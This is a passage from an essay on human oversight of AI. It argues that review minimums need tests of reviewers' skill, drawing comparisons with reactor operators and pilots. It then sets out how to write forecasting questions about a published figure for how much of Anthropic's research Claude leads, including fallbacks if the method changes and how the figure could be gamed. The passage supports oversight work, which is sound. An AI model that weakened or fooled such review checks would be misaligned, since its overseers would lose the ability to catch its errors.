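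A minimum is still worth having where a mistake would be hard to reverse, because it guarantees that someone has the authority to refuse. It doesn't give that person the time, information or skill to know when to refuse. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends testing directly whether reviewers have these, instead of treating the presence of a human in the loop as sufficient. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists practical measures, such as making reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's recommendation, and auditing a sample of the cases where they agreed with it.

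Older industries already combine participation rules with tests of skill. According to Gan and Gan, a licensed American reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter to stay on active status, and must pass an operating test every year. An airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. People can perform these duties badly, but the rules at least require practice, whereas RAND's minimum requires only a vote. A stronger minimum would require board members to decide some cases each quarter without AI and to catch a minimum share of planted errors.

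### What a forecasting question should specify

Forecasters also need to know how an indicator could change. One example is the question "Will Claude lead at least half of Anthropic's AI research and development by August 2027?" Anthropic's figure for August 2026 was 26%, but the answer could depend on a new scale, a new judge or a decision to stop publishing the figure.

A clear question specifies the source and whose figure counts if Anthropic and an outside evaluator disagree. It uses a fixed definition, in this case work at level 4 or above under the method Anthropic published in September 2026. It lists the month the figure describes separately from the publication deadline, and specifies whether later revisions count and whether 49.6% rounds up to half.

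The question also needs a fallback in case the series changes. If Anthropic publishes figures under both the old and new methods, the question should be resolved using the old one. If it publishes only the new one, a named outside evaluator could estimate the figure under the old method. If no such estimate exists by a fixed date, the question should be void. Counting a missing figure as a "no" would make the forecast depend partly on whether Anthropic publishes a comparable figure. Suppose there is an 80% chance that it does, and a 50% chance that such a figure reaches half. The right forecast is 50% if a missing figure voids the question, but 40% if it counts as a "no".

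Forecasters should predict the number that the source will publish, allowing for any gaming they expect, because that number decides the question even if the true share is different. If people can bet money on the answer, the rules should exclude anyone who helps to produce the figure. Otherwise the market gives them a new reason to distort it, as bets on the temperature in Paris gave someone a motive to tamper with a sensor.
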